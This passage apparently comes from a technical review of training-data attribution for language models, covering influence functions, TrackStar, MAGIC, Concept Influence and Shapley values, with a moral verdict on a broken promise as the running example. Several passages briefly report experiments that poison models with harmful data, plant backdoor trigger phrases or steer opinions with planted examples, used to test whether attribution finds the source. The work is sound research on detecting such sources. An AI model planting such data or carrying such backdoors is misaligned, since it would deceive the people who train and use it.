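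But no single passage had much influence. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but 1% of a scan of 10 million passages is 100,000 passages. In the largest model, none of the eight plotted queries had a passage with an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. A value of 0.1 means that one extra copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 1.1. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these replies from many passages together.

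### Storing gradients for a whole corpus

Later methods compress each document's gradient into a short list of numbers that can be stored on disk. Tracing a new verdict then becomes a search through the stored lists.

The usual way to shrink a gradient is to multiply it by a fixed matrix, but shrinking an 8-billion-parameter model's gradients to about 4,000 numbers each would require a 128-terabyte matrix. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, needs only about one gigabyte for its matrices. Like EK-FAC, it relies on the fact that a layer's gradient is a product of input signals and error signals, and it shrinks the two sets of signals separately before multiplying them. Choe and colleagues applied it to Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, much of which they assumed was in the model's training data. The stored gradients filled 3.5 terabytes. LoGra then scored about 79,000 pairs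 of queries and documents per second, compared with 12 for EK-FAC, hence the headline figure of a 6,500-fold speed-up. On models small enough to retrain up to 1,800 times, it was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, then scored all 365 million passages in that corpus without pre-selection. Their method, TrackStar, first divides each entry of a passage's gradient by its typical size, so that a few large entries don't dominate the rest. It then uses a random projection to reduce the result to 65,536 numbers and applies an approximate Hessian, which also reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the question template. Finally, it scales every vector to length 1 and computes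 the score as the dot product of the passage's vector and the query's.

Without the final scaling and the approximate Hessian, a passage stating the right fact appeared in the top ten for only 1.5% of the queries, because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked above it. Scaling alone raised that to 39%, and the full method reached 52%. But scaling removes the size of a document's effect and keeps only its direction, so a TrackStar score doesn't estimate how much removing the document would change the log-odds. The scores only rank documents by how specifically they push towards an answer.

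Chang and colleagues tested the rankings on 5,415 factual prompts, such as which country a college is in, and compared TrackStar with BM25, an ordinary word search that doesn't use the model. They checked whether the passages each method retrieved stated the fact, and whether they influenced the model. They measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on a passage and recording the change in the probability of the answer.

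| | Queries with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word search was better at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar was better at finding text that moved the prediction. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact moved the model less than TrackStar's choices did. Some of those choices made sense on a second look. A passage saying that a poet was born in Amsterdam supports the guess that he spoke Dutch. Others worked by brute repetition: when the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, one of the top passages repeated the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" over and over. (The gap between stating and moving did narrow as models grew and trained for longer.)

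So a document that makes a moral argument about the promise may not be one that helped cause the model's verdict. BM25 would probably return essays on whether promises bind after death. TrackStar, which researchers have since applied to social and moral test questions, might return those essays too, or it might return a page that contains the word "wrong" forty times. But the evidence that such a page matters would come from an added training step, so it would leave open whether the model got its verdict from that page.

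The same experiments show that a method can look respectable in a small test and be useless on a real corpus. On a metric where 1 means that a correct sentence always ranks first, an earlier method called TRAK scored 0.401 against about 300 distractors, but only 0.001 when there were 19.6 million sentences to choose from.

*LoRIF* (2026) compresses the stored gradients further and reports results for a larger model, Apertus-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The passages it identified affected that model 1.5 to 2.2 times as much as those LoGra identified, and it used less storage. EK-FAC still predicted the effects of retraining better where that test was possible, but it was orders of magnitude slower.

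Corpus size is harder to scale up. TrackStar's index took up 87 terabytes, and at that rate the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining would need about 3,200 terabytes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an index of a full training corpus in about 11 billion chunks, 30 times the number of passages in TrackStar's index, but it searches by similarity of meaning and computes no gradients. Such a search could find documents that discuss the same dilemma in different words, but, like text matching, it would not show whether they influenced the model's verdict.

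### Sampling nearby models

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, do away with the Hessian. They nudge the trained model's parameters at random, in a way that keeps them near their present values and favours settings with a low training loss. After each nudge they record the loss on every candidate document and on the query. The influence of a document is then

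influence of *z* on the verdict = −Cov(*L*(*z*, θ), *m*(θ)),

where Cov is the covariance over all the nudged models. If the log-odds of "wrong" tend to fall whenever the model gets worse at predicting a sermon, the sermon has a positive influence. In the earlier example with five documents, the undamped version of this formula predicts a change of −0.4 from removing the document with the rating of 3, exactly as the classical formula does. The two can differ when the loss surface is less regular.

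The approach covers the whole network, including attention layers, and can score single tokens. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". On the largest models tested, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but that test had only 400 training passages and 18 queries, and speed depends heavily on these numbers. The method must recompute the loss on every candidate passage for each of its 2,000 nudges, so scoring TrackStar's 365 million passages would take 730 billion loss calculations. Kreer and colleagues could use retraining to check accuracy only for a network with about 2 million parameters, where their method roughly matched EK-FAC and took five times as long.

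### Differentiating through the training run

The methods described so far start from the finished model and estimate what training would have done with different data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead works backward through the training run. It first computes how sensitive the traced output is to the final parameters. It then reloads the model's state before the last update, along with the examples in that update, and calculates how much each example's weight mattered at that step. It passes the sensitivity back to the previous update and repeats the calculation until it reaches the start of training. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all the steps.

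MAGIC assumes neither convergence nor a single optimum, two of the conditions that neural networks violate. Its predictions are far more accurate than those of any other method in this section. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on instruction data, then retrained it many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the examples. MAGIC's predicted losses on test questions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the older methods. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects correctly, which the others did not. Its accuracy declined as the share of removed data rose towards 20%, as expected, because it still extrapolates linearly.

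The methods being compared don't predict quite the same thing. Training twice on the same data, in a different order or from different starting values, gives two different models. Most attribution methods are designed to predict the average result over such runs. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the order and starting values fixed and predict what a particular run would have produced with different data. That is arguably what the user in the promise case wants to know. But if another run on the same data would have answered "permissible", the answer "wrong" is partly due to chance, and a list of documents can't fully explain it.

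Tracing each quantity this way costs three to five times as much as training the model. For Ettinger and colleagues' largest model, that would be roughly $8 million to $14 million per verdict. A short post-training stage is a more realistic target. Training must also be repeatable, and smooth in the sense that small changes in an example's weight have proportionate effects. Many standard set-ups are not smooth in this sense. A simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the underlying technique and also used models of no more than 2 billion parameters.

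Needing one backward run per quantity is less of a problem for moral verdicts because a single run can trace any weighted combination of queries, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. The promise verdict, averaged over reversed questions and several wordings, is such a combination, so it would need one run instead of a dozen. When users want separate scores for many queries, Chen and colleagues estimate them from a smaller number of well-chosen combinations. This method beat the alternatives in tests on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

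### Tracing a disposition instead of an answer

All of these methods can trace a single answer, but an answer contains a lot besides the moral judgment being studied. *Concept Influence* gives an example in which a fine-tuned model, asked about revenge, recommended a weapon and added remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

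The proposed remedy, Concept Influence, traces a trait represented inside the model back to the training data. At each layer, a model represents its input as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction, written as a vector **v**, along which the activations move when the model displays a trait such as malice or flattery. The dot product of **v** with the activations measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the answer in the influence formula with the gradient of this dot product, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

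Kowal and colleagues, who developed Concept Influence, fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, warped opinions or faulty mathematics, depending on the dataset. Training on such flawed data can make a model behave badly well outside the subject of that data. They scored every example, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained, and had another model rate the result for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, Concept Influence was better than ordinary influence functions at identifying the examples that caused the bad behavior. For insecure code, training on the full dataset produced a rating near 1, while training on a small selection of top-scoring examples produced a rating about ten times higher.

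The method is no faster than ordinary influence functions, taking 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, against 1,161. The 20-fold speed-up that Kowal and colleagues report is for a much simpler technique, the vector filter, which skips gradients and multiplies each example's activations by **v**. It took 57 seconds. The filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, which doesn't resemble malice, but it did best of all on a real post-training dataset of human-written conversations. Training on that whole dataset raised the "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3, while training on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions.

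This approach could suit a general moral disposition better than a single verdict. Strictness about promises, for example, should appear across many cases and wordings. A verdict about one dying poet also depends on the details of the story, the format of the question and the model's tendency to use the word "wrong", and the influence formula traces all of these together with the strictness. A direction for strictness would leave out most of these other factors. It would also help explain how sources that share no subject matter with the case, such as a manual on military discipline, could influence the verdict.

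The results then depend heavily on the direction. A direction found by comparing strict answers with lenient ones might represent a stern tone rather than strictness, and the top documents would then be stern ones. Tracing the disposition also wouldn't explain the promise verdict unless strictness produced it, which the user could test by suppressing the direction and asking again. A more modest alternative is to trace the average log-odds over many different promise cases. This requires no theory of what the model represents internally, although the calculation still includes the answer words.

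### The methods side by side

Controlled comparisons of these methods are still small. One setting in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) had 500 candidate documents and 200 queries, and used gradients for only the 130 million parameters of an add-on to the main model. Even in that setting, minor implementation details made a big difference. For example, leaving in the blank padding before short texts could make the plain gradient dot product perform no better than chance.

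Every method in the table requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot audit a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 this way unless the developer cooperates.

| Method | Largest model and corpus | What it approximates | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 52 billion parameters; at least 10 million passages | The Hessian, layer by layer, without attention layers | Final weights and candidate training text |
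| LoGra | 8 billion parameters; 1 billion tokens | Gradients and Hessian, in compressed form | Final weights, training text and 3.5 terabytes of storage |
| TrackStar | 8 billion parameters; all 160 billion tokens of the corpus | Gradients and Hessian, in compressed form, ignoring the size of each document's effect | Final weights, statistics from the optimizer, the whole corpus and 87 terabytes of storage |
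| LoRIF | 70 billion parameters | Gradients and Hessian, compressed further | Final weights, training text and storage |
| Bayesian influence functions | Models with billions of parameters; 400 passages | The range of nearby models, from a random sample | Final weights and repeated passes over the candidate text |
| MAGIC | 2 billion parameters; three instruction datasets | Only the step from a small change in weight to full removal | The complete training run, in a form that can be repeated exactly |
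| Concept Influence | 8 billion parameters; fine-tuning datasets | The Hessian, as in EK-FAC, and the trait, as one direction | Final weights, activations, fine-tuning data and a direction for the trait |

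## The case that influence scores are too unreliable to identify sources

An influence calculation always returns a ranked list of documents, and a wrong list looks the same as a right one. Sceptics argue that for neural networks the lists are wrong too often to show where a moral judgment came from. Their objections were first made about small image classifiers and now cover language models too. Some of these objections can be answered much better than others.

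### Scores that disagree with retraining

The neural network on which Koh and Liang succeeded had only about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far that success extended. They varied the network's depth, width, architecture and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), as well as the method of approximating the Hessian and the test example. Each time they compared the influence scores with the effects of retraining, mainly by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

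For a network classifying iris flowers, small enough to compute the exact Hessian, the correlation between influence scores and the measured effects of removing training examples and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. On handwritten digits, it fell from 0.87 for a small network to 0.22 for one with 50 layers. Even for a single small network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, so someone tracing one moral verdict would not know where in that range their scores fell.

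The worst result came from ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, where the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But the retraining results were also noisy. When the original model was trained for two more passes through the complete data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. Removing one photograph could easily have a smaller effect. Basu and colleagues suggested measuring the effects of groups of training examples instead.

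Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, later re-examined these experiments because the reason for the fragility was still unclear. By then, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had proposed an explanation. They split the mismatch between scores and retraining into five parts:

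- **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one where the finished model sits, and influence functions only describe the finished model's neighbourhood.
- **Damping.** The constant that makes the Hessian invertible also holds the parameters close to their present values.
- **Unfinished training.** If the original training stopped early, retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the missing example.
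- **Linearization.** The formula extends a straight line where the true path curves.
- **Solver error.** Practical methods only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

Bae and colleagues measured each of the five parts of the mismatch by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, for several kinds of model. All five parts were small for logistic regression. For neural networks, including a two-layer language model, the first three accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues don't count those three as errors, because they think influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity.

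That question concerns what they call the **proximal Bregman response**. It starts from the finished model and pushes it to predict one document slightly worse. Two penalties hold the model back, one for changing its predictions on the training data and one for moving its parameters. The response is how the model changes under this pressure. ("Proximal" refers to staying close, and "Bregman" to the formula that measures the change in predictions.)

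The scores matched this response far better than they matched retraining. The table gives the correlations for five image networks trained on handwritten digits. The retraining correlations are rough because there were so few deletions, but that can't explain such a large difference.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
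| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Researchers still use this reading. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the same response as the reference for estimates about groups of examples.

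The reply justifies the formula, but it leaves out much of what the user in the promise case wanted to know. On this reading, a high score for a sermon means only that the verdict would weaken if the finished model were made slightly worse at predicting the sermon while its other predictions stayed nearly fixed. The same calculation would work for a sermon written after training ended. Bae and colleagues argue, plausibly, that this is enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples, but a user who asks where an answer came from wants to know how training produced it.

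### Failures in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence scores on two fine-tuned chat models, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and used three tasks for which they thought they knew the right sources.

In one task they mixed 20 examples of harmful instructions and replies with varying numbers of harmless ones. They then traced harmful answers and checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20. The figures below are for Llama2-7b. RepSim, the comparison method, uses no gradients and instead finds training examples that produce similar activations inside the model.

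| Share of harmful examples | Three gradient-based methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |

Picking an example at random would have been right 8% of the time, more often than any of the gradient-based methods. Those methods traced one answer about insider trading to tips on recycling paper and an explanation of linear regression. A source of moral verdicts might well be as rare as the harmful examples were in this test, or much rarer.

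The other tasks gave similar results, except for arithmetic problems, where the gradient-based methods scored 98% or more. When Llama2-7b classified sentences by emotion, the example these methods ranked first had the right emotion 27% to 33% of the time, against 88.5% for RepSim. When Li and colleagues planted trigger phrases that unlocked harmful behaviour, the gradient-based methods found an example with the right phrase 72% to 73% of the time with one phrase, but only 26% to 43% with five.

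The objection that these tests only reward methods for finding examples that look right does not apply to the harmful data, because Li and colleagues had checked the cause directly. Llama2-7b complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful ones. The harmful examples were the source, at least as a group, and the scores mostly missed them.

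Li and colleagues propose three causes:

1. **Damping can swamp the Hessian.** In the earlier two-parameter example, the curvatures were 10 and 0.5, and the rare document B outranked the common document A once the calculation included them. With a damping constant of 100, the scores become 5/110 ≈ 0.045 for A and 1/100.5 ≈ 0.010 for B, so A leads again, by almost the same ratio as in the plain dot product.
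2. **Convergence is hard to establish.** The accuracy of the gradient-based methods was poor and unstable over the course of fine-tuning.
3. **Changes in parameters may not track changes in behaviour.** Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters equally far (0.13 on their measure), but the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.24 percentage points in one case and by 90.71 in the other.

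The third cause is less damaging than it sounds, because the influence formula accounts for the direction in which the parameters move as well as the distance, and two moves of equal length can have very different effects on a verdict. On the first cause, Li and colleagues tested two fairly low-compute approximations and the plain gradient product, but not EK-FAC, and Hong and colleagues found that better curvature estimates improve attributions in small networks. The results are therefore a strong warning against the low-compute methods, and against trusting any method on a rare source until someone has tested it on one, but they don't show that every gradient-based method would fail.

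### The property or something that accompanies it

A document may score high because of something incidental. This worry is acute for moral content, which always appears alongside other features. A page that condemns broken promises probably also has the word "promise", a stern tone and a story about friends or money. *Under the Influence – of What?* tests this problem on grammar and facts, where researchers can control it.

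Sindlinger and colleagues split a corpus into text that contained a chosen property and text that did not. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the text without the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which gave them good reason to credit the removed text with the success. For each item, they then counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed text. The models were GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

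On average, the scores did favour the right text. But the success rate depended heavily on the property:

| Property | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | about 51% |
| Words that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore") | about 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
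| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

For reflexives, an ordinary word search achieved 100%. The errors on facts are more worrying. A sentence that supports "Paris is the capital of France" should presumably mention both Paris and France. Among the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, only 19% mentioned both entities in the fact and 66% mentioned just one. In another count, 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these verbless results to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The top documents for a moral verdict could likewise contain no moral judgment.

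However, a document can influence a model without having the property. Many of the misses were still loosely related. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Finding out whether such sentences contributed requires retraining, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* provides the best answer so far.

In that study, Dai, Zhou and colleagues trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked every sentence with EK-FAC and set aside those that directly showed the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch. For comparison, they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or sentences chosen by word search. In all, they retrained 270 models and tested them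 on sentences not used in the scoring.

Removing the high-scoring sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. For sentences in which "only" permits a word such as "ever", accuracy was 84% after random removal and 42% after targeted removal. Removing the high-scoring sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon but only 0.3 points on the others. Removing the sentences chosen by word search generally reduced accuracy much less.

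This is the best evidence against the sceptics, because the scores identified influential text that a reader would probably have missed. It also changes how to interpret the low success rates in *Under the Influence*. For a typical phenomenon, only 5.7% of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences showed it directly, but removing the indirect ones had a large effect. So the method has not necessarily failed on the promise verdict if the documents it lists don't discuss promises.

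But the experiment supports the scores only for groups of tens of thousands of sentences, not for the ranking of sentences within a group. The largest drops tended to be on grammar that the models had barely learned. Each attribution also averaged over hundreds of test sentences, while the verdict on the promise is a single case.

The grammar studies could also rely on written rules to decide which sentences contain "himself" or "anymore". Nobody has such a rule for text that gives a good reason to keep a promise. A partial substitute is a contrast like the one in *Under the Influence*, where subtracting the scores for the incorrect sentence proved essential for reflexives and for words that need a negative. The user could contrast two versions of the promise story, one in which the dying friend released the woman from her promise and one in which he did not. The traced quantity would be

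*m*(promise still binding) − *m*(released from promise),

where *m* is the log-odds of "wrong". A general liking for the word "wrong" cancels, and what remains is closer to the part of the verdict that depends on the promise, although a document could still affect the contrast through the word "released".

### Errors that build up during training

Following the training run step by step, as MAGIC does, doesn't guarantee accurate scores. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that also follow the run but require less computation, and sorts their errors into three kinds: the formula may not match the actual training procedure, it may use approximations, and the hardware may introduce small random differences. The hardware errors were minor.

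The most serious mismatch is in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Existing methods assumed plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters directly against the gradient, but developers almost always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single update and rerunning the rest of training.

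| Model and learning rate | Rank correlation, old formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction roughly doubles the correlation in most of these rows, so much of the earlier unreliability came from a fixable mistake. The remaining error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Text from early in training therefore gets the least reliable scores. This could distort any comparison between pretraining text and the example answers that come later, which is the comparison that matters for the promise verdict.

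Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the size of the true error. An investigator could use them to discard scores that are probably worthless, at least at the modest scales tested.

### Two runs, two rankings

Two training runs on the same data give different models, so influence scores may rank the documents differently for each model. The runs usually differ in their random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices.

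In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show that a small change in training order can greatly change an influence score. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the positions of two images of the digit 1 between runs. One of these images received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Influence functions and two other common methods, TracIn and TRAK, also picked inconsistent sets of influential images across seeds.

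If the rankings differ, it isn't obvious what a document's influence is. An average over runs is the natural choice, but it can hide whether removing a document changes the verdict. Suppose, to adapt an example from Panda and colleagues, that the log-odds of "wrong" are 0.5. Removing document A lowers them by 0.1 in every run, and removing document B lowers them by 1 in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. The average influence is 0.1 for both, but only removing B ever changes the verdict, flipping it to "permissible" in a tenth of runs.

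Panda and colleagues propose treating influence as a statistical test. If someone sees the outcome of a run, how easily can they tell whether the document was in the data? When the outcomes follow normal distributions with the same spread, the answer depends on a single number,

μ = (shift in the average) / (standard deviation between runs).

Removing the contractor's example reply would lower the promise verdict's log-odds by 0.02. If the log-odds vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, μ is about 0.07, and the best possible guess from one run about whether the reply was in the training data would be right about 51% of the time. Confirming the effect at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 3,500 runs with the reply and as many without. If 104 such replies together shift the log-odds by 2.08, μ is about 7, and a few runs would be enough. The standard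 deviation of 0.3 is invented, but any noticeable variation between runs makes the influence of a single document very hard to verify.

Panda and colleagues estimate their measure from a single training run and report that it reliably detected planted examples that steered Llama-3.1-8B's opinions. This success is more relevant to moral judgments than most, although planted examples may be easier to find than ordinary ones.

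*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reply. It treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines a document's influence as the change in that distribution when the document is missing. The change may be in the average, the spread or the whole shape. In a simple curve-fitting task, the most influential data point depended on which change was measured. Removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another hardly moved the average but made the predictions far more variable. A document could similarly make the promise verdict more consistent across runs without making it any stricter on average.

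They also proved, without assuming that the loss is shaped like a single bowl, that influence functions can follow from this picture as an approximation to following a long training run. The proof makes other assumptions, but it helps explain why influence functions work in some neural networks.

Influence can still be meaningful despite the seed objection, but a score must specify whether it describes a document's effect on one training run or on the distribution of runs across seeds. MAGIC's scores measure the effect on one particular run, while a developer deciding what to leave out of the next model needs the distribution. *Under the Influence* used one seed for each setting, which Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The five models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* had different initial parameters but the same data order.

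### Choosing the method and choosing the story

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods with one another. The methods belong to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-similarity models and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 documents from each dataset.

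One of their tests measures how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods from the same family. Across families, only shared words and text similarity predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. Even these figures may overstate how well the methods agree, because the test fits a new prediction rule for every query, so a method that ranked the documents in exactly the reverse order would count as a perfect predictor. Within the gradient family, scores with and without the Hessian predicted each other well, but their rank correlation was negligible.

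Disagreement between families of methods doesn't by itself show that influence functions are unreliable. A word search doesn't measure causes, so it needn't produce the same list. But the lists become weak evidence when an investigator can choose among them after seeing them. Twelve methods, six wordings of the promise question and three ways of sorting the scores (most positive, most negative or largest in either direction) give 216 lists. A critic who suspects that the model moralizes because of religious text has a fair chance of finding a list that supports this view, as does a critic who blames the contractors who wrote the example answers.

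Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. Investigators acting in good faith can easily do the same without meaning to. An investigator who sees recycling tips at the top of a list will suspect a bug and try another setting, but one who sees a sermon about loyalty will probably stop there. Grosse and colleagues filtered irrelevant-looking passages out of their lists while illustrating a method, but the same filtering would be a serious flaw in an argument about where a moral judgment comes from.

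### Checks that would answer the objections

An investigator could test most of the objections, at least on a small model or a short post-training stage.

- **Fix the choices in advance.** The investigator writes down the method, the damping, the wordings, the candidate documents and the rule for reading the list before seeing any scores, and then reports every list.
- **Plant a known source.** They add a few example answers with an unusual moral judgment, make them rare, and see whether the method finds them. Li and colleagues' results show why rarity matters.
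- **Trace control questions.** A question about the same woman and the same poems that calls for no moral judgment should produce a different list. If the same documents lead both lists, they are probably there because of the topic. Gnauck's comparison of questions about animal welfare with other questions about the same subjects was a check of this kind.
- **Repeat the training.** Several seeds would show which documents score high every time and how much the verdict itself varies.
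- **Remove and retrain.** The investigator removes the highest-scoring group and compares the result with the removal of other groups of the same size.

The last check is the most important, but its value depends on the comparison group. That group should match the high-scoring documents in topic, wording and tone, so that only the scores differ. Random documents are too easy a comparison because most have nothing to do with promises. The test should also use promise cases not used in the scoring, along with some unrelated moral questions. If removing the high-scoring group weakens the verdict on the new promise cases clearly more than removing the matched group does, and leaves answers to the unrelated questions mostly unchanged, the high-scoring documents are a source in the causal sense. If both removals weaken the verdict equally, the scores are no better than a search by topic for identifying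 sources.

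## The case that many verdicts have no particular source

The sceptics object that a bad attribution score can point to the wrong document. Another view is that many verdicts may have no particular source to find, even with perfect measurement. Suppose someone could retrain the model as often as they liked, with no noise between runs, and measure the exact effect of every document on the promise verdict. They might still find that no single document mattered, because people have written so often that promises are binding that a model would learn this without any one of them.

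### A thousand equivalent documents

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents that each say, in different words, that a promise to a dying friend still binds after his death. Any one of them is enough to change the model's answer about breaking such a promise from "permissible" to "wrong". Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if a model trained on the rest of the corpus plus a set *S* of these documents answers "wrong", and 0 otherwise.

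The leave-one-out effect of any document is *v*(all 1,000) − *v*(the other 999) = 1 − 1 = 0, but removing all 1,000 takes the value from 1 to 0. An investigator who tested the documents one at a time, without error, would find no source, even though the verdict is entirely due to these documents.

*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small demonstration with a classifier that labels each point by its nearest neighbours. Only three training points had a nonzero leave-one-out value, and none did after the researchers duplicated every point.

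The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit differently. Imagine adding the documents in a random order and retraining after each one. A document's credit is the change it makes when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders:

φ(*z*) = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier documents and *z*) − *v*(earlier documents)].

In the example, only the first document added changes the answer. Each of the 1,000 documents comes first in 1/1,000 of the possible orders, so each gets a credit of 1/1,000, and the credits add up to 1.

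Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed this measure for training data and set three conditions for a fair one. Data points that never change the result get no credit, interchangeable points get equal credit, and the credit for a sum of results is the sum of the credits for each. Leave-one-out values meet all three conditions, although Ghorbani and Zou say they do not. Leave-one-out values fail a fourth condition, efficiency, which Zhang and colleagues include in their list and which requires the credits to add up to the value of the whole dataset.

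A credit of 1/1,000 doesn't really identify a source, though. Every document gets the same amount, and only for the effect it would have had in a corpus without the other 999. The amount also depends on the averaging method. The Banzhaf value, a similar measure, averages over all subsets of the other documents instead of over orders. A document makes a difference only when added to the empty subset, which is one of 2⁹⁹⁹, so its credit is 2⁻⁹⁹⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹.

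### Overdetermination

Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. For example, two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, and either stone alone would have broken it. Taking away just one stone would not have saved the window, yet it seems absurd to say that neither stone contributed to breaking it.

The puzzle matters for any account that explains causes by what would have happened without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes David Lewis's 1973 account as the best known of this kind. Andreas and Guenther (2022) list overdetermination among the cases that trouble such accounts. The leave-one-out effect applies the same test to training data, so overdetermination is a problem for it too.

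Another case on their list is preemption, in which one stone breaks a window and a second flies through the empty frame. Training might work more like this. A model reads its documents in sequence, and once it has learned from the early ones that promises bind, it predicts the later ones well and learns little from them. The early documents then caused the learning, but leave-one-out can't distinguish them from the later ones, because if an early document had been removed, the model would have learned the same thing from a later one.

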